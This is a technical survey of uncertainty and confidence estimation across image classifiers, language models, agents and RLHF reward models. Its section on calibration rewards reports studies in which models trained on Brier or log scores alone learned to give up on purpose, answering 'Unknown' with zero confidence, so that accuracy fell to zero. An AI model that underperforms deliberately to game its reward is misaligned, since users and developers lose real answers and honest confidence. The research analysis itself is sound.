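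| ResNet-18 trained on | AUROC of entropy | Lost to extrapolation | Lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.963 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Clothing | 0.887 | 0.097 | 0.015 |
| House numbers | 0.909 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.857 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 0.020 | 0.175 |
| Average | 0.884 | 0.042 | 0.074 |

Overlap reduces performance more than extrapolation does on average, but the reverse is true for digits and clothing. Separating the two effects this way assumes that the density estimate is nearly perfect, because any flaw in it counts as overlap. Both effects almost disappeared in networks pretrained on ImageNet and then adapted to a task. But that test was easy, because the networks only had to distinguish very different collections, such as satellite images, pets and flowers.

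The theorems and these experiments are compatible because "far from the training data" means inputs with extreme values in Hein and colleagues' work, but ordinary images from an unrelated collection in Pearce and colleagues' work. The second meaning suits a camera, because its pixel values have a maximum. The first suits a database, where a misplaced decimal point can produce an extreme value, and it also matters when an attacker chooses the input. When Hein and colleagues searched for small changes to noise images that would raise confidence, average confidence reached 1.00 in all four of their ordinary networks.

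### When a costlier estimate is worth it

On ordinary test images, wrong predictions usually have higher uncertainty than right ones. Across the twelve combinations of dataset and network for which Jaeger and colleagues report 64-bit results, the top-class probability was higher for the right prediction in 80% to 96% of pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. A developer who only wants to withhold doubtful predictions gains little from a score that takes more computation, unless the method also makes the classifier more accurate. Ensembles often improve accuracy, but they do so by averaging their members' predictions, which doesn't require measuring how much the members disagree.

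Extra computation is easier to justify when unfamiliar inputs are the main worry. In tests by Hofman and colleagues, the clear advantage of ensembles was on pictures of textures and on photos from iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals. Jaeger and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis method, applied to a Vision Transformer trained on house numbers, reduced the AURC on unfamiliar digits from 0.147 to 0.124. On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, the same method raised the AURC from 0.014 to 0.021. A system that faces both problems may therefore need both the top-class probability, for errors on familiar inputs, and a separate detector that its developers have tested on the kinds of unfamiliar input they expect.

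## Uncertainty and confidence in language models

An image classifier's top probability belongs to one class from a fixed list, but a language model writes free text and can express the same answer in many ways. Researchers measure its confidence using three signals: the probability it assigned to the text it wrote, how well its answers agree when it answers the same question several times, and the confidence it states in its reply. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model can be well calibrated on one of these signals and badly calibrated on another. Most users see only the reply, so they have to rely on the stated confidence.

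### The probability of the text

The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its text fragments, called tokens, which are words or parts of words. This product measures confidence in one exact wording. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which are the same answer but count as different texts. Splitting probability between wordings can make a model look uncertain when it isn't, as in these two invented cases:

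| Replies and their probabilities | Entropy over wordings | Entropy over answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" 0.5, "The capital is Paris" 0.3, "It's Paris" 0.2 | 1.03 | 0 |
| "1912" 0.5, "1913" 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The model's wording is less certain about the capital than about the year, although every reply about the capital gives the same answer.

Longer replies also tend to have lower probabilities, because each extra token multiplies the product of the token probabilities by a number below 1. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a reply of 5 tokens has a probability of 0.77 and one of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.08. Researchers often correct for length by taking the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens, so that both replies score 0.95.

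Correcting a reply's score for length by taking the geometric mean of its token probabilities can obscure uncertainty about a single fact. Suppose a model gives a one-token name a probability of 0.3. If the reply is just the name, the score is 0.30. If the reply is a sentence containing the name and nine other tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the score is 0.88, even though the name's probability is still 0.3.

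### Agreement between sampled answers

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures spread over meanings instead of wordings. It works as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. For each pair of answers, use a smaller network to judge whether each one implies the other. If the implication holds in both directions, put the two answers in the same group.
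3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group. If the model's probabilities aren't available, use each group's share of the samples instead.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups.

Suppose ten sampled answers fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1. The groups' shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.90 nats. This entropy is a measure of the form U(x), so it is the same for all ten answers. If C(x, y) is the share of the group that contains y, confidence is 0.6 for an answer in the largest group and 0.1 for the answer in a group by itself.

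A small sample can miss an alternative meaning. If a model gives a second meaning a probability of 0.1, ten samples will all miss it about 35% of the time, and the estimated entropy will then be 0 instead of 0.33. The method also fails if the model always picks the most probable token, because every sample is the same.

The rule for grouping answers can also change the measured uncertainty. Lin and colleagues show ten answers to the question of why the plague in ancient Athens was so devastating, including "a large flock of birds" and "Soldiers returning from battle". Few of the answers contradict each other, so a measure based on contradiction gives low uncertainty. A measure based on implication gives high uncertainty because few of the answers imply each other. The higher estimate is better here, since most of the answers are useless.

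Lin and colleagues also propose scores that need only the text of the answers. One method measures confidence in an answer by its average similarity to all the samples, and uncertainty about the question by the average dissimilarity between samples. If each pair of answers counts as either identical or completely different, the groups of 6, 3 and 1 again give confidences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The uncertainty is 1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1², or 0.54.

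### Scoring the question or the answer

Lin and colleagues tested whether C(x, y) predicts a correct answer better than U(x) does. They sampled 20 answers per question from four older models. The questions came from TriviaQA, the harder Natural Questions, and CoQA, which supplies a passage to read. They used GPT-3.5 to grade each answer as correct or incorrect, and its grades matched human ones about 95% of the time in a small check.

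The table gives the AUROC for the two scores based on average similarity. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a right answer above a wrong one.

| Model | TriviaQA, U | TriviaQA, C | Natural Questions, U | Natural Questions, C | CoQA, U | CoQA, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.871 | 0.946 | 0.759 | 0.840 | 0.782 | 0.849 |
| OPT | 0.872 | 0.928 | 0.779 | 0.835 | 0.765 | 0.841 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.891 | 0.894 | 0.763 | 0.766 | 0.778 | 0.768 |
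| GPT-3.5 | 0.807 | 0.805 | 0.674 | 0.678 | 0.715 | 0.694 |

Confidence was much better than uncertainty for LLaMA and OPT, but not for LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5. A likely reason is that a score for each answer helps only when a model gives both right and wrong answers to the same question. Lin and colleagues measured accuracy on the answers left after rejecting the least reliable ones, averaged over all rejection rates. Their upper limits for this average support the explanation. On TriviaQA, replacing a perfect score for each question with one for each answer would raise the average from 87.0% to 91.2% for LLaMA, but only from 99.1% to 99.2% for GPT-3.5, whose answers to a given question were nearly always all right or all wrong.

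The distinction between uncertainty (U) and confidence (C) matters less in practice for a model that answers consistently. Either score can help decide which questions to leave unanswered. When LLaMA answered only the half of the TriviaQA questions with the lowest uncertainty, its accuracy rose from 62% to about 90%. A few sampled answers per question can be enough to compute a useful score. With 3 answers instead of 20, the AUROC of LLaMA's confidence on TriviaQA was still 0.888.

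In the same tests, semantic entropy's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.766 for LLaMA, well below the similarity scores, and 0.898 for LLaMA 2, slightly above them. Asking the model whether its own answer was true did worse, at 0.592 and 0.651.

### Questions with several right answers

Most tests of these scores use questions with a single right answer, which *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) argues is why the scores look good. The paper compares "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?", whose only answer is insulin, with "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?", which has several plausible answers, including metformin and sulfonylureas. If a model spreads its probability over several answers, that probably indicates a lack of knowledge on the first question, but on the second it may correctly reflect the range of plausible answers.

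They measure a model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of its probabilities from the true distribution over answers. When only one answer is right, this is the log loss, and high entropy guarantees a large error. For example, with five possible answers and an entropy of 1.23, no answer, including the right one, can have a probability above 0.6, so the error is at least 0.51.

Low entropy doesn't guarantee that the answer to a single question is right, because the model may assign high probability to a wrong answer. But a model with a low average error across many questions can't do this often. Suppose the average error is 0.2, and the model gives one answer a probability of at least 0.99 on 80% of questions. Whenever that answer is wrong, the error is at least 4.6. If more than about 5% of these answers were wrong, they alone would push the average above 0.2.

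Neither argument works when several answers can be right. Any probabilities the model gives could match the true distribution exactly, with an error of zero. Or the only right answer could be the one to which the model gives the lowest probability, in which case the error is at least ln K for K possible answers. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those probabilities can distinguish the two cases.

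Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem. If three models each give a different medication a probability of 1, their mutual information, which measures disagreement, is at its maximum. But if the three medications are equally common, the average of the models' predictions is exactly right.

Tomov and colleagues built two question sets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, in which each question has several right answers. They estimated the true distribution of answers by counting how often each answer occurs together with the facts in the question. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. On these questions, existing uncertainty measures did little better than chance at predicting the model's error.

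This result depends on what counts as an error. Suppose a model gives "heat" a probability of 0.98 and the other two components of the fire triangle 0.01 each. Its answer is always right, but its divergence from the counts is 1.9 nats. A model that matches the counts has no error by this measure, and its answer is always right too. Both models are equally useful to someone who wants one component. The near-chance result therefore doesn't show that the scores fail to detect wrong answers. The greater practical danger is that a system that withholds high-entropy answers will decline to answer questions it could answer correctly.

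### Errors the model repeats

Agreement also fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. If it learned a false date from its training text, 20 samples may all contain that date, and the semantic entropy will be zero. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't detect such errors.

A model may repeat an error even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) examined wrong answers from Llama and Mistral models to questions they could answer correctly in other circumstances. The models gave a significant share of these wrong answers with high certainty, and many right answers with lower certainty. Even the best certainty threshold could not cleanly separate the wrong answers from the right ones.

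A language model's internal activity may indicate uncertainty that its answers don't show. In an example from Liang and colleagues, the sampled answers of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to a maths question agreed on a wrong answer, so semantic entropy was low. But the model's hidden state, the list of numbers it passes from layer to layer, was close to a direction associated with uncertainty. This is a single example from a very small model, and using such a signal requires access to the model's internals and, usually, labelled examples to train a detector.

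### Confidence in words and numbers

Asking a model to state its confidence requires neither access to its probabilities nor repeated sampling. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than text probabilities in models trained to follow instructions. This is partly because instruction training and training on human preferences often harm the calibration of text probabilities, as OpenAI documented for GPT-4, though they often raise accuracy. By contrast, base models, which have only learned to predict text, are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

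The way developers score models encourages overconfidence. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting uncertainty. Training on human preferences can also lead a model to adjust its confidence towards what the user already believes. Models trained for conversation are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it.

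Models can also express confidence in words such as "possible" or "almost certain". Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected 115 such phrases from studies in psychology and decision science. They gave each phrase a number based on an average of 336 human ratings, from 0 for "impossible" through 0.50 for "toss-up" to 0.99 for "definite". They prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to use these phrases in their answers and converted the phrases into numbers, averaging them when an answer contained several.

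The resulting scores predicted correct answers better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. For GPT-4o on SciQ, a set of science questions, the AUROC was 0.047 higher than for entropy over wordings and 0.056 higher than for semantic entropy. For GPT-4o on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the AUROC was below 0.5, so stronger phrases went with wrong answers slightly more often than with right ones. Overall, the phrases predicted correct answers less well than the best other methods.

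Part of the reason is that models use these words differently from people. They often write "possible" when they are much less uncertain than a person using that word would be. Duan and colleagues therefore fit a new number to each phrase by minimizing the log loss on answers they know to be right or wrong. For example, if answers whose only such phrase was "possible" were right 85% of the time, the best number for "possible" would be about 0.85. The method also pulls the numbers for phrases with similar meanings closer together, which helps with rare phrases.

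With the fitted numbers, a single reply predicted correctness about as well as methods that sample many replies. But a number fitted on easy questions would be too high for hard ones. Software can use the fitted numbers, but a person who reads "possible" will still take it in the ordinary sense.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering, tend to state high confidence whether or not they are right. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per maths problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5. Most had one of a few high values, as did most of the wrong answers.

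### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model to state its confidence more accurately. The model tries many responses, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A proper scoring rule seems like an obvious reward because it favours reporting the true probability. With the Brier score, a response with stated confidence c gets −(1 − c)² if the answer is right and −c² if it is wrong.

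A serious flaw of this reward is that a model can maximize it by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0, which earns the highest possible reward, 0. If the model instead tries to answer correctly and has a probability p of being right, the best it can do is state a confidence of c = p. Its expected reward is then −p(1 − p), or −0.21 at p = 0.7. Proper scoring rules come from fields such as weather forecasting, where the forecaster can't influence the outcome, whereas a language model writes both the forecast and the answer being forecast.

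One remedy is to add 1 to the reward for a right answer. The expected reward for an honest attempt then becomes

p − p(1 − p) = p²

which is positive and rises with p, so trying harder always pays. The size of the two parts matters. If the Brier part counts k times as much, the expected reward is p − kp(1 − p). Its slope near p = 0 is 1 − k, so for any k above 1, a small chance of being right is worse than none.

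| Reward | Deliberately wrong, c = 0 | Honest, p = 0.2 | Honest, p = 0.5 | Honest, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier alone | 0 | −0.16 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Correctness plus twice Brier | 0 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.48 |

If a model's reward weights the Brier score twice as heavily as correctness, giving up is the better choice on any question where the chance of success is below one half. If the reward uses the log score instead and weights it equally with correctness, the threshold is about 0.65.

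Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models really learn to exploit this. They trained Qwen 2.5 (3B) on two sets of maths problems and two versions of HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several sources. The modified version omits two sources at random, making some questions much harder. The table shows the model's accuracy after training, on medium-difficulty questions in the first three columns and hard questions in the last.

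| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | Modified HotpotQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 75.5% | 39.4% | 42.5% | 65.7% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus twice Brier | 75.2% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 65.1% |
| Correctness plus log score | 69.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 64.7% |
| Correctness plus Brier | 74.8% | 38.0% | 41.8% | 65.0% |

Training with either the Brier score or the log score alone reduced accuracy to almost zero on every set. Instead of attempting an answer, models could produce responses such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Adding an equal reward for correctness, a combination that Damani and colleagues had proposed earlier, kept accuracy close to that of a model trained for correctness alone.

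With twice the Brier score, accuracy on modified HotpotQA fell most on the questions the model was most likely to get wrong. It fell from 62.7% to 53.0% on easy questions and from 21.0% to 9.6% on hard ones. This fits the theory, but the theory doesn't fully explain the result on DeepMath. The model trained for correctness got 53% of the easy DeepMath questions right, so many of them should have been worth attempting, yet the other model's accuracy fell to zero on those too. If giving up earns more reward than trying on most of the training questions, a model may learn to give up on all questions.

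Giving the log score less weight can also make it safe. Tan and colleagues multiplied it by about 0.19, which removes the incentive to give up unless the chance of success is below 1 in 203. Accuracy then stayed close to normal on all four sets. They report that results for two newer models, Qwen3 (4B) and Gemma 4 (E2B), largely agreed with the theory.

Safe rewards can still produce different kinds of confidence. A model trained only for correctness was the most overconfident, since its reward did not depend on the confidence it stated. On BigMath, the same model was well calibrated when trained with a reward that combined correctness and the Brier score. Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalize underconfidence more than overconfidence, or the reverse, and these generally shifted stated confidence in the intended direction.

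### Confidence values the model never tries

Such training can improve calibration without making stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the same combination of correctness and Brier score. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC did not improve. The model still stated only a few confidence values and had mostly changed how often it used each one. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a hard set of maths problems, than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

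Reinforcement learning can reward only the responses that a model produces. If a model almost never states a low confidence, it almost never finds out that a low confidence would have earned more. Wang and colleagues show that the push towards a given value is

(probability of stating the value) × (its expected reward − the average reward)

Suppose a model's answer has a 0.3 chance of being right, and the model states a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.3. Under the Brier score, the expected reward is −0.57 for stating 0.9 and −0.21 for stating 0.3, so 0.3 is better. If the model already states 0.3 half the time, the push towards 0.3 in training is 0.09. If it states 0.3 only 2% of the time, the push is 0.007, about 13 times weaker, so a model that rarely states the better confidence starts correcting more slowly.

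CalibSFT is an extra stage of training before reinforcement learning that teaches the model to use the whole range of confidence values. It samples 50 responses to each question and gives each one a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 20 of the 50 responses are right, the right ones get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. The targets still average 0.4, the question's success rate.

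The model then learns the targets from both right and wrong responses, but learns the reasoning only from right ones so that it doesn't imitate its own mistakes. Because 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1, the developers also choose an equal number of responses for each target value. This loses the guarantee about the average, though calibration remained comparable in their checks.

Across 16 sets of maths and general reasoning questions, starting from CalibSFT improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers for all five reinforcement learning methods tested, with similar accuracy. These targets can teach a model to state a confidence of 0.7 for one response and 0.2 for another only if something in the question or the reasoning distinguishes the two before anyone has checked the answer.

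### Agents that take many steps

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser and building on its earlier results. Its confidence can refer to the current step or to the success of the whole task, and good calibration on individual steps doesn't ensure good calibration on the task. For example, an agent that states a confidence of 0.9 at each of ten steps, and is right 90% of the time at each, can still overestimate its chance of completing the task.

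| How the errors occur | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| All in the same runs | 0.90 |
| Independently of each other | 0.35 |
| Never two in the same run | 0 |

Every step is perfectly calibrated in all three cases. Multiplying the ten confidences gives 0.35, which is right only if the errors are independent. They rarely are, because each step builds on the earlier ones, so an early wrong assumption can cause errors in every later step.

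Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, measured the stated confidence of four models in agent runs of up to 50 steps. They compared it with a baseline that uses only the current step number. The models' stated confidence did not consistently beat this baseline.

Lin, Lan and colleagues also found that agents were overconfident late in their runs, but averaging over all steps hid this. Suppose an agent always states a 0.7 chance of completing its task. If the runs still going at step 10 succeed 80% of the time and an equal number still going at step 40 succeed 60% of the time, the average is 70%. The agent looks perfectly calibrated overall, even though it is overconfident at step 40, when it may have already spent a lot of money or changed files that are hard to restore. They therefore recommend measuring calibration separately at several points in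 a run.

An accurate estimate of an agent's chance of failure isn't enough to decide whether a person should step in, because it doesn't show whether the person could help. An agent trying to book a full flight has almost no chance of success, and a person who took over would do no better. If the agent has instead misread the date, its chance may be just as low, but correcting the date would save the task.

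## What uncertainty means for a learned reward function, and whether it tracks error

In the experiments with maths problems, developers could reward a language model by checking its answers. Nobody can check a summary or a piece of advice that way, so developers usually train a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to score responses. Researchers call the whole process reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, which are easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. It took 900 comparisons of short video clips and less than an hour. They asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

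### From comparisons to rewards

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a number, r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the rewards of two responses A and B into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

The reward margin is the difference between the two rewards. The sigmoid function σ is the two-class version of softmax, and the margin is the gap between the two logits.

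| Reward margin | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of preferring A | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

Training minimises the log loss. If the rewards are 2 for A and 1 for B, the loss is 0.31 when the rater prefers A and 1.31 when the rater prefers B. Each comparison pushes the winner's reward up and the loser's down equally, in proportion to how unexpected the result was. The push is 0.27 if A wins and 0.73 if B does.

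The formula assumes that margins add up, so if people prefer A to B with probability 0.73 and B to C with probability 0.73, they must prefer A to C with probability 0.88. Real preferences can break this rule, for example when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The formula also assumes that raters almost never make mistakes when the margin is large, so one careless choice against a margin of 10 produces a loss of 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters choose at random 10% of the time, which keeps the loss below 3.

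### Four things that can be in doubt

Calling a reward model uncertain may mean that it has low confidence about which of two responses is better. When comparing them, the model acts as a two-class classifier with the classes "A is better" and "B is better", so top probability, entropy and the size of the margin all give the same ranking of pairs by confidence. This confidence applies to a pair of responses, so a reward of 12 is no more certain than a reward of 2.

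Raters may also disagree with each other. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) puts typical agreement between raters at 60% to 75%. If each rater independently makes the majority's choice with probability q, two raters agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so 75% agreement corresponds to a q of about 0.85. Even a reward model that always picked the majority's choice would match a single rater at most about 85% of the time, however much data it was trained on.

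The usual Bradley-Terry model attributes all the noise in preference labels to the rater's choice. Each response then has one true reward, and any uncertainty about that reward is epistemic, as *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, explains. Some researchers instead let the reward vary around a mean, which pulls the preference probability towards 0.5. If two responses' mean rewards differ by 2 and each reward has a standard deviation of 2, the preference probability is 0.73. A margin of 1 without reward noise gives the same probability, so labels for that pair alone can't show which description is right, however many are collected. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) puts one distribution on each response's features to represent ambiguous preferences and another on the final layer's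 weights to represent the model's lack of knowledge.

Reward models may also disagree with each other, as any networks trained on limited data can. More comparisons can reduce this disagreement, but not the disagreement among raters.

Raters' choices may also fail to capture what people value. Gleave and Irving recount an earlier case in which Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons of article summaries, and the resulting model learned to copy each article's opening sentences. Ziegler's team blamed time pressure, since raters could treat copied sentences as a quick sign that a summary was accurate. A reward model trained on such labels could be confident, well calibrated, and in agreement with every member of an ensemble, yet still miss what people value. More labels from the same hurried raters would make it more certain without correcting the error.

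Ordinary uncertainty estimates can't detect this problem, because they measure how much models trained in the same way agree. The doubt here is about the way of training: who the raters are, what instructions they get, how long they have, and whether their choices express their values at all. The developers are trying to communicate something through the labels, but the labels may have several reasonable interpretations.

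Any classifier's training labels may be wrong, but a biopsy can often show that a dermatologist mislabelled a photograph, while no test can show the correct reward for a piece of advice. Developers can still measure part of the uncertainty by varying the procedure. For example, they could train one reward model on choices by hurried raters and another on choices by raters who had an hour, and see where the two differ. This covers only the variations that someone thought to try, and a person would still have to decide which model to rely on.

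### What a probability of 0.5 can mean

A preference probability of 0.5 may mean that two responses are equally good, or that the model has learned nothing useful about them. The table shows four hypothetical situations in which two reward models have the same average probability, 0.5.

| Situation | Margins from the two models | Mutual information | Effect of more comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
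| Every rater finds the responses equally good | 0 and 0 | 0 | Confirm 0.5 |
| Half the raters firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B | 0 and 0 | 0 | Confirm 0.5 |
| The models drew opposite conclusions from little data | 3 and −3 | 0.50 | Show which model is right |
| Neither model has learned the feature that matters to raters | 0 and 0 | 0 | Reveal a preference |

More comparisons would help both when two reward models disagree and when they miss the same flaw, but disagreement identifies only the first case. If neither model has learned to detect a faulty legal citation, both may give a sound answer and a faulty one the same reward, just as they would if the answers were equally good.

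Christiano and colleagues let their raters distinguish two of these meanings. A rater could mark two clips as equally good, which counted as a label of 0.5 for each, or say that they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out of the data. This avoids training the model to treat incomparable clips as equal. But the model will still output a probability for any such pair it is given later, and the output won't show that people couldn't compare the clips.

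### Rewards have no fixed zero

A single response has no observed correct reward, unlike a photo of a cat, which has a correct label, or tomorrow's temperature, which will be measured. A rater's choice can show that one summary is better than another, but not that the better one deserves a reward of 2.

Adding the same constant c to both rewards changes no prediction, because the constant cancels:

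σ((r(x, A) + c) − (r(x, B) + c)) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. If raters compare only responses to the same prompt, a reward of 5 for a poem and 3 for a recipe doesn't mean that the poem is the better response. The scale of the rewards does matter, since doubling them all would raise a preference probability of 0.73 to 0.88.

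This is a problem for anyone who measures uncertainty by the spread of an ensemble's rewards. In each row below, two models score the same two responses.

| Rewards from the two models | Preference probabilities | Standard deviation of each reward | Standard deviation of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (12, 11) | 0.73 and 0.73 | 7.1 | 0 |
| (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

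The models in the top row agree on everything that can be learned from comparisons, yet their rewards have a standard deviation of 7.1. The standard deviation is only a tenth as large in the bottom row, where the models prefer opposite responses. A system that treated a high standard deviation as a warning would flag the top row instead of the bottom one.

Taking the lowest reward in the ensemble to be cautious has the same problem. If one model gives two responses rewards of 2 and 1, and the other gives them 11 and 12, the lowest rewards are 2 and 1, so the second model's opposite preference has no effect only because its rewards happen to be higher. *Helping or Herding?* calls the minimum and the median meaningless when models have different additive constants.

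One remedy is to centre the rewards by subtracting each model's average over the responses to a prompt. Both (2, 1) and (12, 11) become (0.5, −0.5), so the standard deviation between them falls to zero. In the bottom row of the table it stays at 0.7, as it should. Christiano and colleagues did something similar by rescaling each model's rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation.

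*Helping or Herding?* builds the centring into training by adding a small penalty, η(r(x, A) + r(x, B))², to the loss for each pair. If η is 0.01, the penalty is 5.29 for rewards of (12, 11), 0.09 for (2, 1) and zero for (0.5, −0.5), although all three pairs have the same margin. RewardUQ calls this step crucial and says that researchers often overlook it. But its own search for the best settings for an ensemble of small networks selected no centring penalty for three of the ten starting models. In those cases, a different penalty held each network near its starting weights, which may have limited the drift.

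The other remedy is to ignore the rewards and measure the variance of the margin:

variance of margin = variance of r(x, A) + variance of r(x, B) − 2 × covariance

A constant that differs between models adds the same amount to both variances and to the covariance, so it cancels out of the variance of the reward difference. It also doesn't affect the variance of the preference probability.

Margins help to interpret large spreads in the rewards from real ensembles. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models independently and measured the variance of their rewards for the same response. The median variance was above 3.8 in every dataset. Because this could happen even if the models' rewards differed only by a constant, the paper also measured the variance of the margins, the differences between the rewards of accepted and rejected responses.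 That variance would be zero if the models differed only by a constant.

The Laplace approximation has the same weakness in another form. For a reward model with a linear final layer, the data constrain the weights through the differences between the two responses' features. If a feature equals 1 for every response, its difference is always zero, so no amount of data can reduce the uncertainty about its weight, and only the prior limits it. With a prior variance of 100, one of the settings that RewardUQ tried, this feature alone gives every reward a standard deviation of 10 but adds nothing to the uncertainty of any margin.

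### Calibrated probabilities and weak warnings

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement between reward models tracks their errors. They trained the models on 92,858 human comparisons of Reddit post summaries and tested them on another 50,719, plus 2,284 comparisons of news summaries as unfamiliar data. To build an ensemble, they copied one pretrained language model several times and gave each copy a new final layer with random weights. They trained all the weights of each copy on its own random half of the training comparisons.

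The preference probabilities were well calibrated, and calibration improved with larger models and more data. Individual probabilities could still be wrong, because a model can be calibrated on average while giving easy and hard pairs the same confidence.

Gleave and Irving then tried to use uncertainty to save labels. Their method drew 16 comparisons at random and requested a label for only one of them, until it had 4,096 labels. They tried three rules for picking:

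- the comparison in which the model had the lowest confidence;
- the comparison with the greatest variance between the ensemble's preference probabilities;
- Thompson sampling, which picks one member of the ensemble at random and takes the comparison that this member predicts the highest reward for.

None of them did significantly better than picking at random.

Choosing pairs on which the model has low confidence may work poorly because it favours pairs on which raters are split, where one more label teaches the model little. Choosing pairs by the variance between models should avoid such pairs, so its failure is more surprising. The variance may be a bad estimate of what the models have yet to learn, or picking the highest variance may be a bad rule. The comparisons may also have all been about equally informative, in which case no rule could have helped.

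To test whether a reward model's uncertainty tracks its error, researchers trained a reward model on all the human data and treated its probabilities as the truth. They drew new labels from those probabilities and trained ensembles on some of them. They then measured each prediction's error as its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true probability. The rank correlation between this error and the variance across the ensemble was 0.25 with 3 models and 0.36 with 42. At best, the variance explained about 13% of the variation in error.

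A rough calculation shows that this helps little. If errors and uncertainty estimates were both normally distributed, the most uncertain of 16 comparisons would have an error 1.8 standard deviations above average with a perfect estimate. With correlations like these, the error would be about 0.5 standard deviations above average for 3 models and 0.7 for 42.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the shared pretrained model is the cause. Fine-tuning needs few labels because each copy stays close to the pretrained model, which also keeps the copies close to each other. This explanation fits the data, but they didn't test it directly by training an ensemble from several different pretrained models. They also studied only summaries, where random choice may be unusually hard to improve on. Since the correlation rose with ensemble size, they speculate that thousands of models might be enough.

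Even a weak correlation has some use. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) kept only the half of a reward model's predictions with the lowest uncertainty. With most existing methods, including ensembles and dropout, this half was generally more accurate than a random half, though results varied by dataset and measure of error. Under the same bell-curve assumption, if the correlation were 0.36, keeping only this half would lower the average error by about 0.3 standard deviations, which is a real improvement but would leave many bad predictions.

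### Choosing which comparisons to label

Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, take over four years of full-time work. A rule for identifying the useful comparisons would save a lot of money, so other researchers have kept looking for one.

Christiano and colleagues had already tried such a rule on simulated robots and Atari games. They trained three reward models, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models' predicted preferences varied most. By Gleave and Irving's count, this reduced the number of labels needed in about three quarters of the tasks. Christiano and colleagues call the rule a crude approximation and report that it worsened performance in some tasks.

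Later work on control tasks also reports fairly positive results for choosing comparisons by uncertainty. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), this clearly beat random choice for deep ensembles and the Laplace approximation, but it failed with dropout and did no better than random choice with the paper's own method. *LEMUR* (2026) found only a modest gain from choosing the most uncertain pairs, and the amount of behaviour shown in each clip mattered more.

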